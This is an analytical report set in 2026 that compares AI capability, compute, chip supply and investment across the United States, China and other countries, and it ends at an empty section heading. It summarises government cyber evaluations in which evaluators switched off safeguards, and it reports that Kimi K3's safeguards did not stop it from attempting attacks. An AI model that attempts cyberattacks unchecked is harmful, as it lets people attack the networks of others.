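In May 2026 Epoch AI compared open-weight models with closed ones, whose developers do not release the parameters. This is close to comparing China with the United States, because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the American frontier models are closed. Between 1 January and 28 May, the best open-weight model was on average 8 points and four months behind the best closed model.

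Those two figures don't seem to fit together. Since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year. At that rate the lag should be

8 ÷ 14 × 12 ≈ 6.9 months.

Most of the difference comes from Epoch's rule for deciding when one model has caught up with another. ECI scores are estimates, so Epoch recalculates the index many times, each time on a random resample of the benchmark results. It counts an open-weight model as having caught up with an older closed model if the open one scores higher in at least 5 percent of these recalculations. A model can therefore count as caught up even if its ECI score is several points lower. Four months of progress is about 4.7 points, so the rule accounts for a little over three of the eight points.

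Epoch's figure rises to six months if the open-weight model's central estimate has to be higher than the closed model's. The remaining difference of about a month probably reflects the uneven pace of progress. The frontier rose from 153.1 in mid-November 2025 to 161.7 in late April 2026, well above the long-run trend of 14 points a year, so eight points took less time than that trend implies.

Epoch's seven-month and four-month estimates cover different groups of models and use different rules for a tie, so they don't show that China nearly halved the gap. The proper comparison for the four-month estimate is Epoch's earlier estimate for open-weight models, which was three months for January 2023 to October 2025. By that comparison, the gap grew slightly.

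### Conflicting measurements in 2026

Other groups used very different methods to measure the gap in 2026. Stanford University's AI Index used Arena, a website where people vote on which of two unnamed models gave the better answer. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five fields. Bloomberg Intelligence, a financial research firm, compared overall performance and cited the LiveBench ranking, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested how well Kimi K3 could carry out cyberattacks (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

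Several figures come from the Intelligence Index, the testing company Artificial Analysis's weighted average of benchmark scores. The Korean journalist 박 (2026) reported its scores on 26 October in *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권*, and Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026) gives later scores. In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind.

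| Date in 2026 | Source | What it compares | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Stanford AI Index | Votes on Arena | 2.7% |
| April | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks | About 8 months |
| June | Bloomberg Intelligence | Overall performance | 6% |
| July | scaling01 | Kimi K3 on the Intelligence Index | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| July | scaling01 | Kimi K3 on the ECI | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
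| July | UK AISI and CAISI | Kimi K3 in a 32-step cyberattack | 28.5 steps against 17 |
| 26 October | 박 | Kimi K3.1 Pro on the Intelligence Index | 3 points |
| From 27 October | Huxiu | Best models on the revised index | 12 points |
| 27 November | Ahmed | News analysis | Up to 9 months |
| 8 December | Huxiu | MiniMax-M4 on the revised index | 18 points |

The percentages suggest that the models are nearly equal, but they are hard to interpret because Arena's ratings, like chess ratings, have an arbitrary zero, and only the differences between them are meaningful. If the leader's rating is about 1,500, a 2.7 percent lead is roughly 40 points, and voters would prefer the leader's answer about 56 percent of the time. That margin is narrow, but it reflects only the questions that visitors to the website choose to ask. If both models can answer most of those questions well, the votes will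 depend largely on style. The state-owned China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3 percent in October, which it called the lowest on record. Within three weeks, the Intelligence Index was moving in the opposite direction.

### Hard tasks and private tests

CAISI's results for DeepSeek V4 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 show how much depends on the choice of tasks.

| Benchmark | Task | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
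|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Competition mathematics | 100% | 97% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science questions | 96% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing faults in public software | 81% | 74% |
| PortBench (private) | Rewriting a program in another language | 78% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | Abstract puzzles | 79% | 46% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 71% | 32% |

GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro perform similarly on mathematics and science, but GPT-5.5 solves far more of the tasks in the last three tests. CAISI combines all the results, using a method like Epoch's, into a score of 1,260 for GPT-5.5 and 800 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. This difference means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are more than twelve times those of DeepSeek V4 Pro.

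DeepSeek's own tests placed V4 level with American models about two months old, whereas CAISI placed it level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old. CAISI chose its benchmarks before it had the results and checked its set-up by reproducing DeepSeek's score on GPQA-Diamond. These steps reduce the concern that CAISI, as a US government body, might favour American models. Epoch also rates V4 close to GPT-5, at 149.2 points against 150.

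The eight-month lag is DeepSeek's, though, and DeepSeek was not necessarily China's leader. Moonshot had released Kimi K2.6 four days before V4, and Epoch rates it higher, at 151.0. By Epoch's one-point rule, Kimi K2.6 was about five months behind when it was released.

Kimi K3 trailed the best American models even further on the hardest tasks in the cyber tests. One test, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs web programs in Chrome, and measures how far it gets in turning each into a working attack. Kimi K3 never reached the final stage, in which the attacker can run any code on the target, while the best American models reached it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. The other test simulates an attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed it once in ten attempts, while the two best American models completed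 it six and seven times.

AISI and CAISI had switched off the American models' safeguards for these tests, so the results measure what the models can do, not what the public can get from them. Kimi K3 didn't need this change because its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks. It did better than GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese lab Zhipu that had been the strongest open-weight model for cyberattacks a month earlier. In *Import AI 465*, Clark (2026) reports a separate AISI analysis that found the gap between open and closed models in this field had shrunk over the year. So China was far behind the US in July, but it had been catching up.

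### A ranking that changed overnight

The Intelligence Index is the clearest example of how a change in a test can look like a change in the models. *Recent open weights model launches* (Artificial Analysis, April 2026) reported that the best open-weight models were 6 points behind GPT-5.5. On 26 October, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked fourth in the world with 55 points, 3 behind the best American model. The next day Artificial Analysis introduced version 5 of the index, and the American lead grew to 12 points even though neither country's models had changed.

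The new version raises the weight of tests with private questions or answers, which are harder for developers to train for, from 45 to 60 percent of the total. Four complex tasks that a model must carry out largely on its own now make up 55 percent. On the one covering independent scientific research, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 63 percent and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 13 percent. On a test of real software engineering, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 46 percent and the DeepSeek model, then the best open-weight model, scored 28 percent.

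Kimi K3 also lost points as the index changed. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) gave it 57 in July, while Artificial Analysis' later *Kimi K3 (Max)* gives it 44. The researcher Sebastian Raschka, who keeps a gallery of these scores, warns that differences between versions may reflect changes in the tests as well as in the models. Interim changes began before version 5. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA-Diamond because the top models had little room left to improve on it, and added more private tests.

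Chinese models can also do well on questions they have not seen. On AA-Briefcase, a private test of office work such as preparing spreadsheets from thousands of input files, Kimi K3's rating of 1,543 was second only to Claude Fable 5's 1,574. In July, Kimi K3 was weak in particular kinds of work, above all cyberattacks. However, Epoch finds that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, so its estimate of a four-month gap may be too low.

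The second increase, from 12 points to 18, is a real change because it happened within one version of the index. According to Huxiu, the best American score rose from 58 to 65 in little more than a month, as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google released new models, while the best Chinese score rose by one point. By 8 December all of the top ten models were American and the best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, ranked twelfth, whereas in January a Chinese model had ranked fifth. The 18-point gap is strong evidence that the summer's narrowing had stopped, but it can't be converted into months without scores for older American models on the same version.

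### Price, copying and models nobody can test

Rankings like these mostly leave out what a model costs to run. In April CAISI looked for an American model similar to DeepSeek V4 Pro in ability and price and found only GPT-5.4 mini. DeepSeek was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks. It was therefore competitive for a buyer with a fixed budget, even though it was eight months behind the best models.

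That advantage doesn't extend to every Chinese model. In July, the average task cost $0.94 with Kimi K3 and $1.04 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but only $0.04 with DeepSeek V4 Pro (Artificial Analysis, 2026). By December, Zhipu's GLM-5.4 cost $5.08 per task and scored 42, while OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol cost $1.01 and scored 57.

Some of the catching up may also depend on distillation, which means training a model on the output of a stronger one. scaling01 notes that Anthropic has repeatedly traced such efforts to Chinese labs, but that outsiders don't know how much they helped. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible reason for the model's poor cyber results. This is plausible, because a model trained on another's answers learns little about subjects the other refuses to discuss. American labs have been making their output harder to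 copy, which Huxiu lists with limits on chip supply among the pressures on Chinese developers. If distillation has helped a great deal, China depends more on the leading labs than its scores suggest.

These comparisons all leave out models that labs have built but not released to the public. Anthropic's staff had access to Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, and the company announced it on 7 April, with access limited to selected organisations. scaling01 estimates the model's ECI at about 161, higher than that of any public model at the time.

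scaling01 also distinguishes two kinds of lag. The backward-looking one, which Epoch uses, measures how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. The forward-looking one estimates how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present level. From the trend in July, scaling01 expected Chinese models to match Mythos Preview around March 2027, 11 months after its announcement. The backward-looking lag for Kimi K3 on the same scale was about five months. The forward-looking figure is a forecast, so it is much less certain, but it is closer to what a government wants to know when it asks how long a lead will last.

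By the most defensible estimate, China's best model was four to six months behind on general ability in mid-2026. The gap was wider on difficult cyberattacks and close to zero on everyday office work. The lead grew in the autumn.

### The third countries

No model from outside the United States and China comes close to these levels. Of the countries most often named as candidates for a third pole, only France and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) have models in Epoch's table of 1 September 2026. The lags below are calculated by applying the one-point rule to the scores in that table. Each lag runs from the date the leaders moved past the country's best model to 1 September.

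| Country | Best model with a score | ECI | Behind the US | Behind China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 157.3 | 6 months | – |
| France | Mistral Medium 3.5 (April 2026) | 142.5 | 17 months | 13 months |
| UAE | Falcon-180B (September 2023) | 111.7 | At least 42 months | 34 months |
| South Korea, Japan, India, Canada | None | – | – | – |

Mistral Medium 3.5, the latest large model from the Paris lab Mistral, is 20 points behind Claude Fable 5. At 14 points a year, that is also a lag of 17 months, so the two ways of calculating it agree. Given the uncertainty in Mistral's score, the lag behind the United States is between 16 and 21 months. Google's Gemma 4 31B, a fairly small open-weight model released the same month, has almost exactly the same score, so a government can download a model of that ability from an American company.

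The UAE's row mostly reflects a lack of recent tests, since Epoch's last score for a UAE model dates from May 2024. The empty row means that Epoch had too few public benchmark results to rate those countries' models, not that the models scored zero. The lack of results suggests that few outsiders have thought these models worth testing against the frontier, which is a weak sign that nobody is planning around them.

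France's position was once much better. In July 2024, Mistral Large 2 was 2.5 points behind the best American model. From February to May that year, Mistral's best model was about four points ahead of the best Chinese model that Epoch has scored. In September 2023, the UAE's Falcon-180B also scored higher than any Chinese model then in the table. The margins of error on these early scores are several points wide, so the exact order is uncertain, but it would have been reasonable to rank France level with China in early 2024.

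France fell behind when progress sped up. The frontier rose by about 6 points a year before the first reasoning models and by 14 afterwards. DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, four months after OpenAI released its first. Mistral released one in June, nine months after OpenAI, and it scored 134.2 when R1 had already scored 139.7. The present two-country order in AI models is thus only about two years old. Such quick changes give some hope to anyone trying to become a third power, but they also mean a country can easily lose its place when the method of building models changes.

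Britain is harder to classify. Google DeepMind is based in London, and its Gemini 3 Pro had the highest ECI score of any model when it came out in November 2025. Epoch listed the lab under both Britain and the United States in its 2025 data, but only under the United States in May 2026. The later label is better for counting AI powers, because an American company owns the lab and the British government cannot direct its models or computing power. That would change only if Britain gained some real control over the lab.

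### A threshold for frontier developers

Another way to count is to see which countries have a lab that meets a set minimum. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, August 2026) does this in studying AI rules outside the two leading countries. It defines an AI middle power as a jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer but still influences how others use and regulate AI. A jurisdiction hosts a frontier developer if a developer headquartered there had trained a general-purpose model with at least 10^26 arithmetic operations by 30 July 2026, according to published outside estimates. The threshold comes from SB 53, a Californian law on frontier AI.

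The sample includes France, Germany, Britain, South Korea, Japan, India, Canada, the UAE and the European Union. Schwab and colleagues treat France and Canada as borderline because Mistral and the Canadian company Cohere both train general-purpose models, but they estimate that neither company qualifies as a frontier lab. The researchers chose the twenty jurisdictions because they lacked a frontier lab, so the study is not independent evidence that they lack one. But the researchers did examine the strongest candidates and found no reason to exclude any of them from the sample.

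The threshold is also a poor test of who is at the frontier. Epoch estimates that training Alibaba's Qwen3-Max took 1.5 × 10^25 operations and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10^24, both far below the threshold. Even GPT-5, by a speculative estimate, used only 6.6 × 10^25. On those figures, China would not have qualified in early 2026, when Kimi K2.5 was fifth on the Intelligence Index, although newer models such as the much larger Kimi K3 may have crossed the threshold since. Training compute is an input, and Chinese labs have built more capable models with a given amount of it than the threshold implies. Mistral's score is better evidence against France being a pole than the compute threshold is.

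### Capability and power

Benchmark scores settle the first test for a pole but provide only hints about the others. A benchmark tests one copy of a model on one task at a time, while a country's power also depends on how many copies its chips can run at once and whether its companies and agencies know how to use them. Two countries with equally good models could therefore differ enormously in what they can do. Scores also don't show whether a lab could build the next model if its rivals stopped selling it hardware or letting it learn from their models' output.

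The gap in ability can also grow while the lag in months stays the same. A seven-month lag meant a gap of 3.5 points when the frontier rose by 6 points a year, and it means about 8 points at the present rate. The gap would widen further if the leaders sped up again, and there are signs that they could. Huxiu reports that the share of Anthropic's model development led by Claude under human supervision rose from under 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August. At OpenAI, the daily work done by AI agents per researcher rose from half a working day in May to 5.7 working days in October. Segal expects that middle powers would never catch up under these conditions.

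Disagreement about the gap also affects stability. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, a leader who believes a rival is close has more reason to cut precautions. In July 2026, an official in Washington could have read that China was about six weeks or about five months behind, depending on the index, though both figures described the same model. The six-week figure makes a rushed release easier to justify, even though it comes from the index that gave less weight to the hardest tasks.

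How much a lag matters depends on what the country wants to do. A ministry that needs to translate documents or answer letters from the public may lose little by using a model with the abilities of early 2025, so France's 17-month lag could be quite tolerable for that work. A lag is more serious for a government defending its networks, because an attacker will use the best model available. In July, the best American models could turn about half of the flaws in ExploitBench into complete attacks, while China's best model could not do this with any of them.

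## Counts of chips, data centres and money

A country that can build a good model still needs chips to train the next one and to run the current one for millions of users. The second test for a pole is whether it can secure such inputs for itself. Most of the evidence is estimates, because few owners publish how many AI chips they have or where they keep them. Estimates of China's share differ by a factor of three, but all put the United States far ahead.

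### How researchers estimate compute

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* uses the method with the widest reach, which starts from sales by the five largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei). It uses company earnings, analysts' research and press reports to work out how many chips each has delivered. Because some chips are much faster than others, it converts them all into H100-equivalents, named after an Nvidia chip from 2022, based on how many 8-bit calculations each chip can do per second. Google's TPUv7 can do about 2.3 times as many as the H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

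Sales data cover most of the world's supply, but they show who bought a chip, not where it is. They also include chips that are not yet in use, since installation can take weeks or months after delivery. Smaller designers are missing from the data, which matters most for China because Huawei is the only Chinese designer included.

Customs records help researchers locate chips, because almost all advanced AI chips go through packaging plants in Taiwan and shipments can be followed from there (何, 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*). Smugglers avoid accurate paperwork, but their shipments sometimes leave a mismatch between countries' records. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, treats the difference as a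 sign of smuggling. It probably is, though trade statistics rarely match exactly.

A third method is to list individual clusters, the groups of linked chips that companies and governments announce. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) did this and captured only 10 to 20 percent of the world's total, though the researchers believe the split between countries is still broadly right. The Chinese data are the weakest, and the Federal Reserve (2026) treats Chinese figures of this kind as lower bounds because they include only verified systems.

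Satellite images are the most direct evidence. AI chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so the cooling equipment outside a building indicates how much power the chips inside can draw. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* tracks this equipment at a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia. In March 2026 one building had its cooling towers, but no vapour rose from them and a crane still stood over the roof, so Epoch AI did not count the building as fully running. By 12 May the crane had gone, cars were parked in front, and coloured smears over the fans showed they were turning. Epoch AI then raised its estimate for the campus from 42 to 87 megawatts (MW).

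Such estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. A site listed at 946 MW could therefore easily have a true capacity anywhere from 680 to 1,320 MW. Sites below 100 MW are hard to find, and Epoch AI acknowledges that a picture of a roof may not show who owns the chips or who uses them.

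### How the shares have moved

In May 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of the performance covered by the cluster survey, China had 15 percent and Europe had about 5 percent, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives newer figures from October 2026, which use customs records and count chips that China makes itself. In these figures, 72 percent of the compute acquired since 2022 went to the United States and about 10 percent to China, which matches the estimate that Vashistha cites.

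China's fall from 15 to 10 percent might be partly due to the change of method. Comparisons within one data series are more reliable, and they also show the United States gaining. 何 reports that the US share of new compute reached 78 percent in the first half of 2026, against 72 percent for the whole period since 2022. Ownership has also become more concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 63 percent of the world's AI compute in early 2024 and 71 percent at the end of 2025.

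| What is counted | China's share |
|---|---|
| Performance of surveyed clusters in China, May 2025 | 15% |
| Compute delivered to China since 2022 | About 10% |
| Compute owned by Chinese companies, end of 2025 | Just over 5% |
| The same, with smuggled chips added | About 8% |
| Electrical power of Chinese-owned AI chips | About 11% |
| Number of AI chips, whatever their speed | About 18% |

The ownership figure, from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), excludes smuggled chips. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 is roughly a third of the country's total compute, and including it would raise China's share from a little over 5 percent to about 8 percent.

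The last two rows are higher because Chinese chips are slower and use more electricity for the same work. The Horinger campus has about 480 H100-equivalents per megawatt, while Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee, has about 1,180. China therefore looks twice as large in the power figure as in the estimate of what its chips can do. Performance is the better measure for training and running models. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* takes the power figure from Epoch AI's ownership data.

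These are all shares of a total that is growing fast. Epoch AI finds that the compute sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after roughly sixfold growth in 2023. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) put the world total at 17.1 million H100-equivalents. A later figure in Liang's *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (2026) implies about 44 million by July 2026. If the total grows 2.5-fold in a year and a country with 5 percent buys nothing, its share drops to 2 percent. A government that announces a large purchase for delivery in three years may end up with a much smaller share of the world's compute than it expected.

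### One campus under four rules

Compute located in a country may belong to a foreign company, and firms from a third country may be renting it. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) shows how much location and ownership can differ. It divides the AI supply chain into 137 elements and records where companies have their headquarters and where they operate. Companies based in Switzerland are linked to nine positions in the chain, while activity in Switzerland is linked to only one. Vietnamese companies are linked to one position, while activity in Vietnam is linked to four. Liu and Turobov point out that neither kind of link gives a government control by itself.

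Stargate UAE is a campus under construction in Abu Dhabi. OpenAI is developing it with the Emirati company G42 and with Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Whose compute it is, and so whether it counts towards a possible third pole, depends on the counting rule.

| Rule | Country credited | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Location | UAE | The site is in Abu Dhabi |
| Owner of the chips | Probably the UAE | G42 is the likely owner |
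| User | United States | OpenAI will run its models there |
| Chip supplier | United States | Nvidia designs the chips, which TSMC makes in Taiwan |

The UAE gains money, expertise and some bargaining power from hosting the Stargate campus, but the US government decides how fast the UAE's capacity can grow. In a dispute, the Emirati government could cut the electricity or seize the buildings, but Washington could stop the next delivery of chips, and the UAE could not replace the ones it had. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, the reported export agreements let G42 or Oracle, or both, acquire 100,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. With the generation of chips planned for the site, that is about 250,000 H100-equivalents, almost exactly what Epoch AI expects in the first 200 MW. The full gigawatt would hold about two million, so reaching it by the forecast date of January 2028 would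 require a larger allowance or far more powerful chips. A cluster survey would credit the whole campus to the UAE, which might make the Gulf look like an AI power despite its dependence on US exports.

The same rules give odd results for the American labs, the other unusual candidate for a pole. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* explains that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. They rent it from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and smaller cloud companies. A count by owner therefore gives these two labs almost no compute, though they are among the largest users in the world. Google DeepMind is better protected because its parent company owns the chips, and so is xAI, now part of SpaceX. A lab that rents can still be powerful, since the cloud companies need its payments, but a pole must secure its own inputs, and a renting lab doesn't.

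Sales figures for sovereign AI projects may also overstate how much compute states control outside the US and China. Nvidia uses the term for purchases that foreign governments support or arrange, which made up around 15 percent of its AI sales in 2025. Epoch AI finds that companies, not states, appear to own most of this compute.

### China's chips

China's weakness is its chip supply. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and that this could fall to about 1 percent by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory. Other Chinese designers would add some compute, but only Huawei sells enough chips to appear in the sales data.

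The main shortage is of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), fast memory that sits next to the processor and feeds it data. The quantity of memory limits the number of chips a company can make, and the design of the processor limits what each chip can do. For 2028, Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much usable HBM as Huawei and to get 9 times as much compute from each gigabyte. Multiplying the two gives

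11 × 9 = 99,

so Huawei's output would be about 1 percent of Nvidia's. If Huawei also smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory, it would have 11 times as much to work with, and its output would still reach only about 11 percent. The memory gap is shrinking, from 73-fold in 2026, as Chinese production grows. The gap in the processors is widening, from nearly threefold, because export controls keep Huawei's manufacturing several generations behind. Huawei hopes to get round this by stacking circuits on top of each other, but the first AI chip of that kind won't arrive until 2030.

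Buying from Nvidia would be much quicker. Under current American rules, companies can apply for licences to sell China the H200, a chip that does as many calculations per second as the H100 but has more memory. They must show that the sale will not reduce the chipmaking capacity available to American customers, according to Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation*. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce for itself until 2028 or 2029.

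Beijing has its own reasons for not buying H200s. In late November *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cited a Reuters report that about 600,000 of them were in storage in Hong Kong. The Chinese government had let some into the mainland, including roughly 10,000 for each of several large internet companies, but had not approved large-scale imports. The stockpile is almost as large as the median estimate of all the chips smuggled by the end of 2025. It would have raised China's total at that date, about two million H100-equivalents, by 30 percent. Part of China's shortage is therefore now a choice. If the aim is to give Huawei a protected market, China is accepting less compute today for a better chance of independence later, as one would expect of a government that wants to remain one of the main AI powers.

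Chinese companies can also rent chips that stay abroad. This is generally legal, and Epoch AI leaves it out of its smuggling estimate. The ownership and location figures both exclude these rented chips from China's share, so Chinese labs can use more computing power than the 5 to 10 percent in those figures. Nobody has published a good estimate of how much more. Rented capacity helps explain how Chinese models stay within months of American ones, but the chips' foreign owners or a change in American law could cut off access.

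China is strongest in electricity. It used more than 10,000 terawatt-hours in 2024, more than the next several countries combined, according to Haver Analytics. The 99 AI data centres that Epoch AI tracks around the world can draw 20.4 gigawatts, including cooling. Running them all at full power for a year would take about 179 terawatt-hours, less than 2 percent of China's consumption. China could power them all, even with inefficient chips, if it had enough chips to fill them.

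The largest sites reflect this shortage. Liang reports that only three of the more than 60 very large AI data centres operating or under construction in July 2026 were in China. Horinger has 81,000 H100-equivalents, 7 percent of Colossus 2's total.

### What the investment figures leave out

The gap in money looks even wider. Private investors put $285.9 billion into AI in the United States in 2025, 23 times the $12.4 billion they put into AI in China. *US vs China*, a website that compiles such comparisons, takes the figures from Stanford's AI Index.

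Private investment means money that outside investors put into companies. It excludes what established companies spend from their own earnings and what the state spends. In China, the central government, provinces and cities all fund AI through investment funds, subsidised computing centres and state-owned telecoms firms. The Horinger campus has cost an estimated $6.4 billion over three years, half as much as all private investment in China in 2025, yet little or none of it would appear in the private investment total.

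American companies also spend their own earnings, and on a larger scale. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* finds that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. Most of this spending also falls outside the private investment figure. The true ratio could be higher or lower than 23, depending on how much the Chinese state spends.

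Other comparisons suggest that the gap between the United States and China is smaller. China's six leading AI firms earn about 10 percent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, and the United States has received about seven times as much compute as China. A gap of seven to ten times is still very large, and it leaves China with enough money to train good models but much less to run them for the rest of the world.

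### What is running and what is only planned

The largest AI data centre now running is in the United States, and so are the five largest that Epoch AI expects by 2028. The table compares some of the leading sites with the best-known projects elsewhere.

| Site or programme | Running, November 2026 | Planned |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle (US) | 1,037 MW | 1,925 MW in 2028 |
| Colossus 2 (US) | 946 MW | 1,531 MW in 2027 |
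| Huawei Horinger (China) | 170 MW | 351 MW in 2028 |
| Stargate UAE | 0 MW | 1,000 MW in 2028 |
| Seven EU gigafactories | – | Roughly 900 MW for €30 billion |

The estimates for these sites are more reliable than most announcements, because Epoch AI normally includes a site only once construction has begun. Even so, the entry for Stargate UAE is partly guesswork. On 18 November 2026, Epoch AI still listed no working capacity there and predicted 200 MW for 1 December. Its latest satellite image was a year old and showed two unfinished buildings, so it based the date on the progress of a similar data centre in Ajman, which was itself more than a year late. The partners talk of a 5 GW campus, but the image showed no construction beyond the first two buildings.

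Counting planned sites alongside working ones can produce absurd totals. TRG Datacenters' *The World's Top AI Superpowers in 2025* puts the US total at 39.7 million H100-equivalents, more than double the world total that Stanford HAI published the following year. The most likely explanation is that it adds up every cluster in Epoch AI's list, including unbuilt ones.

Europe's plans are modest by these standards. In November 2026, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said Europe would build seven AI "gigafactories", or large computing centres, for about €30 billion, according to Xinhua. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt costs about $38 billion, including chips. At about $1.15 to the euro, €30 billion would buy about 0.9 GW, so the seven centres together would be slightly smaller than New Carlisle is today.

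Later that month the EU's special envoy for industrial AI proposed raising Europe's share of world computing capacity to 15 percent by 2030, according to EUbusiness. Europe 2031 forecasts a share of only about 5 percent, or 21 GW, in 2031. On that forecast, 15 percent would be 63 GW, about 70 times what €30 billion buys at present prices. Costs may fall, and the forecast may be too high, but under any plausible assumptions the gigafactories would not be enough to reach 15 percent. Most of the money would have to come from private companies, and many of those able to spend that much are American.

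A few very large projects outside the United States, China and Europe have a combined planned capacity of almost 24 GW, more than Europe's entire projected capacity. Europe 2031 also counts sites of several hundred megawatts each in Japan, Malaysia and Australia. In October 2025, Google announced a $15 billion data-centre hub in the Indian city of Visakhapatnam, and Nvidia said it would supply more than 260,000 chips to South Korea's government and companies. The hub will be in India but American-owned. The South Korean chips will mostly count as Korean by both location and ownership, but they amount to around 650,000 H100-equivalents, little more than half of Colossus 2's current total. Both projects depend on American chip designs.

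The United States is expanding too. Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) finds that North America accounts for 80 percent of the power in the giant data-centre projects that developers proposed in 2025. Proposals often fail or shrink, both in the United States and elsewhere, but third countries would have to complete a much larger share of theirs than the United States does to gain ground.

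The United States has 72 percent of compute, China has 10 percent and the rest of the world has 18 percent. China and the rest of the world combined have less than the United States, so by that measure compute looks unipolar. The forecast for 2031 is similar, with the United States at a little under 70 percent, China at 15 percent and everyone else at 16 percent.

The rest of the world therefore has more compute than China, but it is hard to call it a second pole because its chips are spread across dozens of countries, American companies own many of them, and no government can direct them all at one purpose. Some of these countries would also side with the United States. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) describes democracies as a group with a narrow window in which to pull ahead, and such a group would combine European, Japanese and Korean chips with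 American ones. China has less compute, but it is under a single government. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) calls AI "fundamentally a two-country race" and points to assets that a count of chips leaves out, including China's engineers and cheap models.

### Suppliers that nobody can bypass

Some countries have little compute but control parts of the AI chip supply chain that everyone needs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) tracks the supply of three components that an AI chip requires: advanced processors, high-bandwidth memory and the packaging that joins them. TSMC makes the processors on machines from the Dutch firm ASML and also does most of the packaging. The South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the memory, and they depend on ASML too. If any of these suppliers stopped work, even the United States could not replace it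 for years.

If Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands acted together, they could halt the growth of AI compute almost everywhere, which may seem enough to make them a third pole. At the present rate of growth, a year without new chips would leave the world with 40 percent of the compute it would otherwise have had.

But a halt in supply would not take away any chips already in use. The United States would keep its 72 percent, and no rival could narrow the gap by buying more. A supplier that halted sales to restrain the United States would do more harm to China, whose economy Epoch AI estimates is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the American economy. The supplier would also lose its main source of income, and Taiwan and South Korea would risk their relations with the United States, which they rely on for protection.

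The threat is more useful in a narrower dispute. A government that controls an essential machine can ask for chips, access to models or an exemption from somebody else's rules, and the larger powers have good reason to listen. These suppliers clearly pass the fourth of the four tests, because others adjust their plans to them. They pass the second only in part, because each depends on the other suppliers and on American customers and technology, and they fail the first.

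China also has a chokepoint, which gives it a way to retaliate when Washington restricts its chip supply. Ruberry (2026) reports in *New report shows US chip industry’s reliance on China* that China holds about 90 percent of the rare earths needed to make semiconductors and supplies more than 5 percent of the equipment and materials that American chipmakers buy. Unlike the Netherlands or Taiwan, China also has labs that can use the chips it does get to build models near the frontier.

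## Records of whose AI the rest of the world uses

If a third pole were forming, some countries should by now rely on AI that is neither American nor Chinese. Nobody keeps a full record of whose models people use, so the evidence comes from downloads, traffic through one marketplace, estimates of how many people in each country use AI, and the choices of a few countries. In all of these, countries other than the US and China supply only a small part of the AI people use.

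### Downloads and derivatives

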